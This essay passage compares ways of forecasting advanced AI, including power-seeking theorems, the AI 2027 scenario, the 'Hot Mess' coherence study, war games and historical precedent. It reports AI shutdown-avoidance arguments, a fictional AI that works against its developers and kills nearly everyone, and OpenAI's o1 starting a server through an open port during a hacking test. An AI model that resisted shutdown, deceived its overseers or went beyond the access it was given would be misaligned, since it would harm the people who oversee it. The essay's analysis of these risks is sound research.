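In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against predicting behaviour by counting reward functions. He imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and that he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options produces many more criminal value functions without making him any more likely to have one. Developers don't assign goals at random either. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

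Thorstad also replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would regard all those states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number. A defender could reply that the outside world contains more outcomes that differ in ways worth caring about. That seems right, but it is a claim about what agents care about, which counting states cannot establish.

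An agent that would benefit from power may still limit how much it seeks and how much it harms others to get it. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks the argument for catastrophe works only if agents want power enough to disempower humanity for it. He also reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This is less convincing, because a model's answer to a question about a terrible plan is weak evidence of what it would do while carrying one out.

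The theorems establish that someone who knows only that an agent's goals concern which state it ends up in should expect it to avoid shutdown, so this tendency is not peculiar to humans. But people know something about how actual AI systems are trained, and the theorems don't show how much that knowledge should change the forecast.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on a similar distinction between steps and results in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls". Who will build superhuman AI, and when, are hard calls. Quirk quotes two of their easy calls in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Nobody knows which lottery numbers a person will choose or which will come up, but that person will almost certainly not win. Nobody can predict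 where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after the cube falls into hot water, but the ice will melt.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the book's argument for the claim in its title. Training shapes a system's behaviour only indirectly, so it will probably leave the system with strange preferences, and very few possible preferences are compatible with human flourishing. A superhuman AI would pursue its own preferences persistently, use up resources that people need, and win any conflict that followed. The book compares that conflict to a game against Stockfish, a chess program so strong that people can be sure it will beat any human even if they don't know what moves it will make. The book also argues that even an AI no smarter than a "moderately genius human" would win, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without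 rest.

The forecasts about the lottery, the melting ice and Stockfish are all easy to make, but for different reasons. A lottery in which players pick six numbers out of 49 has about 14 million combinations, and the machine is built to make each equally likely. Knight called this risk. The forecast about ice rests on a theory of heat that has been tested many times, and the one about Stockfish on a long record of games.

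The claim that people would lose a war against a superintelligence resembles the forecast about Stockfish, although there is no record of such wars. The claim that there would be a conflict at all is more like the forecast about the lottery, because it treats harmless preferences as a few winning tickets among a vast number. But nobody knows how training determines which preferences an AI gets. If it does so more or less blindly, Yudkowsky and Soares are right to be very worried. If developers can steer it even moderately well, counting the possible preferences shows very little, for the same reason that counting criminal value functions showed little about Thorstad. Yudkowsky and Soares may still be right about how it will end, but it isn't an easy call like predicting that ice will melt.

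### Bounds from physics

Some forecasts hold regardless of an AI system's goals or intelligence. No signal travels faster than light, so a message to Mars takes at least three minutes, and an AI with half its hardware on each planet could not react as a single mind. Landauer's principle also limits computation. Erasing one bit at room temperature uses at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a data centre that draws one gigawatt can erase no more than about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

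Ordinary chips use thousands of times more energy per operation than this minimum, so they could become far more efficient before reaching it. Most physical limits are similarly loose and rule out few of the things planners worry about. A superhuman AI could invent a pathogen or take over a stock exchange without coming near these limits.

Physics can also show what is possible. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, called this exploratory engineering. It involves designing a device that nobody can build yet, using only well-tested science and leaving wide safety margins to cover the details that can't be worked out. The design is meant to show that future technology could do at least what the device does, even if nobody wants the device or knows how to manufacture it.

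Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on rockets is a good example from before the term existed. His equation says that a rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its full weight divided by its empty weight. Burning hydrogen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second, and reaching orbit takes a gain of about 9.4 kilometres a second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. So the rocket has to weigh about eight times as much full as empty. That is difficult but clearly possible, and anyone who followed the calculation could have known it half a century before Sputnik.

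Lower bounds of this kind survive new discoveries fairly well. A discovery might give engineers a better way to reach orbit, but it is unlikely to make hydrogen fuel stop working. A scenario writer can therefore safely assume that a superhuman AI could build whatever a careful human design shows to be possible, given enough time and materials. The writer cannot infer from the design whether the AI would choose to build it, just as no one could have predicted from Tsiolkovsky's equation that two superpowers would race to the Moon.

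### Where the comparison with chess gives out

Chess is unusually well suited to forecasting results. Its rules define a win exactly, and a win for one player is a loss for the other. Everybody knows that both players want to win, and nothing about the final position matters except the result.

In the real world, knowing the goal may tell people very little about the parts of the result that they care about. Suppose the system in the data centre lowers the electricity bill by quietly dropping half the customers' jobs. The engineer's forecast of a lower bill was correct, but it left out nearly everything important. Thorstad quotes a more extreme example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to everyone alive so that it can test millions of compounds at once.

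Often people have to infer the goal as well. Arbital suggests looking for a short description of what an agent's past actions achieved, and expecting more of the same. But several descriptions can fit the same past actions. Thorstad cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Its goal seemed to be opening chests, but in a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Both goals fitted its behaviour in training, and only the new environment distinguished them. Superhuman AI would often put itself and everyone else into new environments, so goals inferred from its past behaviour could be wrong.

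In the world, one side can also win without the other losing. An AI system with an odd goal might do better by trading with people than by fighting them, or it might want something that people don't need. Thorstad cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that an agent that likes to keep its options open might have a reason not to disempower humanity, because doing so would leave it with fewer agents to deal with. This doesn't guarantee that it would leave people alone, since it could value a few of those options much less than the land and electricity people use.

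### Whether capable systems pursue goals coherently

The comparison with Deep Blue also assumes that a system keeps pulling in one direction. If more capable systems turned out to be less consistent, they would be harder to predict in their results as well as their moves. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated this by asking how AI models fail. A model might head for the same wrong result every time, or it might do something different on each attempt. They split a model's error into two parts:

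error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are entirely inconsistent.

The researchers tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, but about equally accurate.

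The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were no more consistent, or somewhat less, and that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the larger ones learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. The paper also includes an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 humans, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than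 to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic replied that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A calculation with a single software test shows the problem. Suppose one model passes the test in nine attempts out of ten, and another in one out of ten. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0:

| | Passes 9 times in 10 | Passes 1 time in 10 |
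|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Total error | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Error-incoherence | 90% | 10% |

The better model looks far more incoherent because the little error it has left is inconsistent. A superhuman system that almost always achieved its goals could have an error-incoherence close to 100 percent. The critic adds that in most of the paper's experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. With Gemma 3, another family of models, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions.

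A reply on the paper's behalf conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The finding about long attempts holds up better than the one about size because it appeared even where accuracy was nearly equal.

For a forecast of results, the total error matters more than how it divides into consistent and inconsistent errors. If Deep Blue blundered at random in one game out of a hundred, nearly all of its failures would be inconsistent, but it would still be likely to win. Inconsistency does more damage in long tasks where each mistake makes the next one worse. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but they point out that actions in the world often can't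 be undone and retried.

Their experiments also used tasks with clear right answers, and they believe the models' training had not aimed at the wrong target. If training does aim at the wrong target, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models grow more capable, because the other sources of error would shrink. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar fear, and they cite an early sign of persistence from a test in which OpenAI's o1 had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. A programmer's mistake had left one of the servers not running, and o1 found an open port and started the server itself. One episode can't show how common such behaviour is, but developers want more of it because customers will pay for a system that finishes a long job despite obstacles.

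## The view that detailed scenarios are worth writing

A person may be sure that a superhuman AI would get what it wanted and still have no idea who would build it, who could have stopped it, or what those people would have known at the time. Forecasts of results leave out these details, which scenario writers think are the part people can act on. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe how their fictional AI wins. They thought that saying only that it became smarter than people and then found some way to win would throw away much of the project's value.

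AI 2027 calls its own task "impossible". It compares predicting how superhuman AI would go to predicting how a third world war would go, but with even less precedent. It still considers the attempt worthwhile, for the same reason that it is worthwhile for the American military to game out a war over Taiwan.

### How five people wrote AI 2027

The team started from the present, asked what would happen next, and wrote an account of the months to mid-2025. They repeated this for each following period until they reached an ending, without aiming for any particular one. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, many times, until they had a story they found plausible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter scenario in 2021. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material to make it more engaging.

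For the 2025 and 2026 parts of the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues relied heavily on extending straight-line trends, such as growth in computing power and in scores on standard tests. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from over 100 people. They published separate research on questions the story depends on, such as what goals AI systems might have.

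The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI chiefly to speed up its own research. The story measures this speed-up with a multiplier, where 10 means that the company finds better methods ten times as fast as it would without AI. It attributes about half of AI progress to better methods and the other half to computing power, which grows at its usual pace. With a multiplier of 10, total progress is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5 times the normal rate, which the story rounds to five.

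In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. By October, some of the company's researchers suspect that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against them, while a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has two endings, each following a 6 to 4 vote. In the "race" ending, the committee continues, and in 2030 a successor of Agent-4 kills nearly everybody with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, it votes to slow down, and people keep control, though only a handful of them.

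AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, wrote the two endings in different ways and recommends neither. The writers produced the race ending by following what seemed most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending by looking for the most likely way that people could stay in charge, starting from roughly the same premises. They say this was harder because they had to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult situation.

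### Where the story outruns its authors

The authors considered their forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, and as of December 2026 that period is almost over. From 2027 on, the fictional AI does so much of the research that past trends stop being a good guide, and the authors use their judgement to bend the trend lines upwards.

They split this stretch into milestones, from a system that codes better than the best engineers to one that far outperforms people at every mental task. For each gap between milestones, they estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI, then divided that time by the speed-up from AI. For example, a gap that would take people five years takes five months if AI makes the research twelve times as fast. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to far outperforming people at every mental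 task within about a year. They thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

AI 2027 gives less detail about events once AI thinks much faster than people. It describes the theft of OpenBrain's model closely. The attackers copy a 2.5-terabyte file from 25 servers, taking about 100 gigabytes from each, slowly enough to avoid a noticeable jump in traffic, and finish in under two hours. The thieves are human, and engineers understand the machines involved. By mid-2028, the leading AI thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so six months is equivalent to a century for it. AI 2027 says that institutions may have risen and fallen in that century but doesn't describe any.

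AI 2027 is also vague about its AIs' goals. Agent-4 has a messy collection of drives, and it builds a successor to make the world safe for Agent-4, with "details to be figured out along the way". Agent-4's Chinese counterpart may have somewhat different goals, which the scenario leaves out because they didn't seem important to the story.

Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Kokotajlo and colleagues were not sure that even a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, so theirs uses only ordinary office politics and lobbying, done extremely well. They think the plot would still work if it were no better at these than a typical corporate lobbyist. This resembles exploratory engineering, in that a writer who cannot know an AI's best strategy can describe one that people already use successfully, and treat it as the least the AI could do. Readers may then wrongly conclude that a defence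 against lobbying would be enough to stop the AI.

### A plan, and a society of copied brains

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, uses a scenario to recommend a course of action. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Companies make all their AI research public, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. AI Futures Project doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but it does predict that these effects would follow if they did.

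A conditional forecast like this is useful to anyone who has to choose a policy, but nobody can check it if the condition is never met. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports that the authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance, and an all-out race 25 to 50 percent. On those odds, there is at least an 85 percent chance that nobody will find out whether they were right about the plan's effects. A commenter on AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that the scenario omits the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies, and thought it should list the political assumptions it rests on.

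The economist Robin Hanson took another approach in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumed a single new technology, the "em", which is a working copy of a particular person's brain in a computer, and asked what standard economics and other social science would predict about a society of ems. Anyone with a spare computer could copy a good worker, so workers would stop being scarce. If an em earned 30 dollars an hour and cost one dollar an hour to run, people would keep making copies until wages fell close to the cost of the hardware. Hanson reasons the same way about firms, cities and love.

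Hanson's typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a person. He expected the whole era to last perhaps a year or two, which would feel to the ems like one or two thousand years. He could describe their society at length because he assumed their minds were copied from ours. *AI 2027* says almost nothing about its AI's century. In Vinge's terms, ems are only weakly superhuman.

Hanson also assumed that ems would arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. That now looks unlikely, since nobody has emulated a human brain and systems trained mostly on text already do a good deal of expert work. Parts of the book may hold even if this premise is wrong. The argument about wages, for instance, requires only that workers be cheap to copy. Avin lists the book among explorations from a single discipline, and values such works for their arguments and trends but notes that their predictions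 tend to fare poorly.

### Letting other people play the other side

The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, remarked that even the most imaginative person cannot list what would never occur to him. Role-play partly gets around this by having someone else make the other side's decisions. The person playing China's defence minister, for example, may well think of a move that the scenario's author never would.

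Some evidence suggests that this works. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices predicted very badly when they only imagined themselves in the other person's position, as Wack's team did with Iran. When people acted out the roles and dealt with one another, their decisions matched the real ones much better.

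Avin and colleagues had tried their own game at over 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants. In the looser version, players take roles such as heads of state, company executives or campaigners, and play through 4 to 16 years in four to eight turns. They negotiate and then act, in public or in secret, and a facilitator decides the outcomes, sometimes using a random number. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 percent chance of happening. A history without surprises is unlikely, and the game would produce one if every player always did the most likely thing.

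One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent and a population fairly content on a universal basic income. There was also a general AI, and insiders were between 25 and 75 percent confident that it was safe.

A stricter version has eight fixed roles: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and AI lab heads of Alphabet and Tencent. Players assign researchers to a tree of technologies and roll dice to see whether the research succeeds. Avin and colleagues noticed that in almost all games, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with whatever resources they could spare, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had already caused trouble.

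The game grew into Intelligence Rising, in which four teams, playing two governments and two companies, compete to develop very advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies tended to stress safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Spying was nearly universal, and the theft of AI models was among the most common events. Taiwan often came up, and players sometimes used force over it, but it did not determine how the game ended. Damage to the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it.

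Two of the patterns are directly relevant to scenarios like *AI 2027*. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so no single team won. Races also often ended with two national blocs, one of which used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. The facilitators became much more worried about a war over AI. They also found that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

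It is hard to tell how much of this reflects the real world and how much reflects the game's design. The rules set up a race, so it is not surprising that players raced. The facilitators designed the game, ruled on the players' actions and helped write the paper. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases, and add that the players came mostly from circles already interested in AI strategy and risk. Such players probably know the subject well, but they may also have read the same scenarios. The findings seem more useful as a list of what informed people do under pressure than as evidence of how often governments would do the same.

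Role-play also does little about the hardest part of the problem, foreseeing what a superhuman AI would do, because the person playing the AI can be only as clever as a person. The game does help to show how a president might react to such a system. Avin makes a similarly modest claim for these methods in general, saying that none of them reliably predicts the future of AI but several can widen the range of futures that people consider.

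### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

The main objection to detailed scenarios is that the probabilities of their steps multiply, as they do in a chain of dependent discoveries. If a scenario has ten steps at 80 percent each, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of happening, so a reader could find every step convincing and still be wrong to expect the story. If each step is 60 percent likely, which seems more realistic for a committee that splits 6 to 4, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent.

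Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that they depict one of many possible futures. AI Futures Project calls it "something like our mode", meaning roughly the single most likely outcome. By the same arithmetic, a mode can be improbable and still be much more likely than any alternative. If each of the ten steps either happens or doesn't, there are 1,024 versions of the story. If the steps are also independent, the version in which all ten happen has an 11 percent chance, while any particular version with one failure has less than 3 percent. The original is therefore four times as likely as the next most likely versions. There is also about a 68 percent chance that at least eight of the ten steps happen, so a story that is unlikely to be entirely right can still be likely to get most of its steps right.

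The steps of a real story are seldom independent, though, so an early error can make much of what follows wrong. If China never steals the model in February, its rival project may not be two months behind in October, and the committee then faces a different decision.

A mode can also mislead people about dates. When the scenario came out, the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance of arriving, ran from 2028 to 2035. Suppose a forecaster gives 5 percent to 2026, 15 percent to 2027, 13 to 2028, 11 to 2029 and 9 to 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster puts the chance of a later arrival at 80 percent. In November 2025 the authors added a note to their website to prevent this misunderstanding.

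### What the writing turns up

One argument supporters make for detailed scenarios is that concrete claims let people find out who was right. *AI 2027* forecast that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 65 percent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a skilled non-expert gets about 70. Readers can check that number, but not a claim that agents will "improve rapidly". *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog of co-author Scott Alexander, credits the scenario with predicting the quick rise of coding agents in early 2026.

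They also argue that writing a plan out as a story exposes its faults. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the group's own plan. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers. When they reached that point in the story, they realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping its word, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, which changed their recommendations for what governments should do now.

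AI Futures Project applies the same test to other people's proposals. If a scenario answers automation by retraining workers, its writer has to explain why general AI can't do their new jobs too. It is also hard to see what making developers legally liable for harm would change in October 2027, when OpenBrain's committee fears both losing control of Agent-4 and losing the race. The group admits that liability might still help with other dangers, such as deliberate misuse. It compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client would be foolish not to ask for the blueprint, although having one doesn't prove that the building is a good idea.

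These are the group's own examples, and it calls them oversimplified. A sceptical colleague or a good checklist might also have spotted the missing technology. The example still shows why it helps to write events in order, because the plan looked reasonable until the writers had to say when each part would happen.

The group also tells writers to ask whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, because plans often fail when someone has a reason to cheat. One reader replied that national leaders often act out of ego or whim. The group does allow for actors who misjudge their interests, if the writer explains why.

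The group also acknowledges that detailed scenarios have drawbacks. Readers can't tell which parts of a story its writers are sure of, because it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". Writers may also grow more confident merely because they have imagined the events in detail. The group considers attachment to one scenario perhaps the biggest risk, and advises choosing policies that would also work in many other plausible scenarios.

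### The dispute over a curve

The most thorough criticism of *AI 2027* concerned its models for estimating dates. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, went through the roughly 300 lines of code and found the team open to criticism but the models badly flawed.

Much of the argument was about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite METR's finding that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, but the team also gave substantial weight to faster growth, in which each doubling takes about 10 percent less time than the one before.

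That small change has a large effect. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, the next 3.24, and so on, and the sum of the whole endless series is 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. After 40 months, the curve reaches tasks of infinite length. It also depends surprisingly little on where it starts. Suppose that AI can now do one-hour tasks, and that it needs ten more doublings to do tasks of about a thousand hours:

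| Where AI starts | Fixed doubling time of 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tasks (10 doublings to go) | 40 months | 26 months |
| One-second tasks (about 22 doublings to go) | 88 months | 36 months |

If today's AI could do only one-second tasks, the forecast would move back four years assuming a fixed doubling time in the length of tasks AI can do, but only ten months assuming shrinking doubling times. A forecast that changes so little when the starting point is thousands of times less capable depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Some acceleration is quite plausible, since the doubling time had already fallen from seven months to four, but that drop is weak evidence for this particular curve.

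Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, released an improved model in June 2025, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied to it. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted much of the criticism but argued that such models can still be useful. Its author had already set the chance of the faster growth to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the critique but thought that in several places it demanded too close a fit to past data. The forecasters defended their model as the least bad one available, and said that publishing it let other people see and attack their reasoning. One sceptic answered that a bad model can be worse than none, citing Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

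The forecasters are right that a published model is easier to correct than a private hunch, and titotal's critique is a good example. But a model can also make a hunch look like a calculation, and many readers will see the predicted date and never look at the code.

An error in the curve could change the scenario's plot as well as its dates. Spies could steal a model in 2032 as easily as in 2027, but Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if an AI that outperforms the best programmers came later, they would also expect slower progress after it. A committee with two years to study Agent-4 would face a very different choice from one that had to decide within weeks.

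## The view that earlier technologies are the best guide

Two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will probably change society as earlier inventions did, over decades and with people in control. "Normal" doesn't mean unimportant here, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), "Pretty much like the world in 2025."

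### From a method to a changed workplace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan divide a technology's progress into several stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its wider spread, which may require firms, habits and laws to change. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan gave an AI code editor as an example of a product and people making simple apps with AI as an example of early adoption.

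The stages move at different paces because something different limits each one. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving provides better data, but the process took over two decades. A car that is still learning can kill people, so developers could make each round of testing only slightly more ambitious than the last.

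Use of a product can also lag far behind access to it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. These figures are old by the standards of the field.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis.

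Kapoor and Narayanan worry less than others about fast research because research is only part of the time a new technology takes to have its effects. Suppose a new method takes two years to develop, a product based on it three, adoption ten, and the reorganisation of workplaces fifteen, for a total of 30 years. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total falls only to 28.2 years. The conclusion holds only if AI doesn't shorten the other stages as well.

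AI researchers seem to expect a long delay too. In the 2023 survey, their median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years after their median date for machines that outperform people at every task. The changes that Sarma and colleagues report imply that the gap was 104 years in the survey a year earlier. Because the gap shrank by 35 years in one year, the researchers probably don't hold these estimates very firmly.

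### How factories went electric

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent comes from the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and for nearly 40 years afterwards electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft near the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a big motor but kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then put the machines in the order the work required, usually on a single floor. Owners needed new buildings and new ways to hire, train and supervise workers, and they could find out what worked only by trying it.

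Steam was slow as well. An IMF article (2025) reports that another economic historian, Nicholas Crafts, found that its gains came only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to raise growth much. That was more than half a century after James Watt's first engines entered use.

The precedent is a good one because people understand what caused the delay. It should apply to AI wherever an organisation has to rebuild itself before it can benefit, as a hospital or a court probably does. It applies less obviously to a new company that designs its work around AI from the start.

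### Why they don't forecast superintelligence

Kapoor and Narayanan think the important quantity is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and they don't think anyone can measure intelligence on a single scale. They therefore reject the starting point of many forecasts, which assume that AI will one day be far more intelligent than people and then ask what it would do. Modern people have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who also use AI.

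When a person and a program play chess as a team, the person can hardly do better than let the program decide. Kapoor and Narayanan think few real tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people with simple software at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe good human forecasters are already nearly as accurate as chance allows, so extra computation would add little.

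This prediction is useful because it could turn out wrong. Mathematics already looks more like chess than Kapoor and Narayanan might have hoped, since AI has now helped to settle a problem that had been open since 1859. But they rely mainly on limits such as the need to run experiments on patients or voters, which mathematicians don't face.

Kapoor and Narayanan also decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045. At the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, they say, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Vinge and Popper would have agreed. Kapoor and Narayanan differ from Vinge mainly in thinking that the point beyond which people cannot foresee is still a long way off, which makes it reasonable to plan for the years before it. If that point is only a few years away, their advice leaves out the most important part of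 the future. They accept that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it automates the research that improves it.

### The restatement of November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation and set out their position on a grid. Its axes are how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks to that transformation. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues put themselves in the corner for people who take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

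In an example from medicine, Kapoor and colleagues describe one person who predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases and another who replies that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. They agree with the reply but think the useful work begins with asking how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

They still hold that the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. Their treatment of recursive self-improvement has changed the most since 2025. The original essay hardly discussed it because they thought it would not overcome the outside limits, but measuring progress towards it is now the first item on their research agenda. They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and say that adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change".

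They still doubt that self-improvement is close. Most tests of it use tasks where a computer can easily check success, and they see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. This is fair evidence about those agents, but models change so fast that it may soon be out of date, and they plan to repeat the test regularly.

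### Starting from past cases

The argument from electrification is an informal version of reference-class forecasting. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked to explain the method with a story about a textbook he was helping to write. His team expected to finish in about two years but took eight. After the team made its estimate, Kahneman asked a colleague who had known many similar teams how they had done. The colleague recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

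To use the method, a forecaster chooses past cases that resemble the present one, finds out how they went, and takes the result as a starting estimate. She then adjusts it for whatever is special about her own case. People tend to do these steps in the wrong order or skip the past cases, because the details of their own project are much more vivid.

Suppose she wants to know when AI will clearly raise productivity. She might start with these three technologies:

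| Technology | Start | Clear gains in productivity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's first working engines, 1776 | After 1830 | At least 54 years |
| Electricity | Edison's power station, 1882 | Early 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers | The microprocessor, 1971 | Mid-1990s | About 24 years |

The middle delay is 40 years, which puts the gains in 2062 if she counts from ChatGPT's release in 2022. But each delay is also about 15 years shorter than the one before, and if that continued, the gains would arrive in the early 2030s. She could equally well date computers from 1951, when the first commercial machines went on sale in America. The last delay is then 44 years, and the trend disappears. With only three cases, much of the answer depends on choices that she can't make from the cases alone.

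### A prior from 2021

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a well-known attempt to turn reference classes into a yearly probability of general AI, is now mostly of historical interest. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort researchers were making and that they had not yet succeeded. He asked what chance of success this person could reasonably expect. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* describes his model as a series of yearly trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing general AI.

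The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that estimates such a chance by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials. After 64 years without general AI, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66, or 1.5 percent, for the next year. Davidson saw a serious problem in the rule's starting point, a chance of 1 in 2 before any real trials, which implies that researchers in 1956 were as likely as not to build general AI within a year. Even the optimistic organisers of that summer's workshop at Dartmouth College hoped only for significant progress from ten men in two months.

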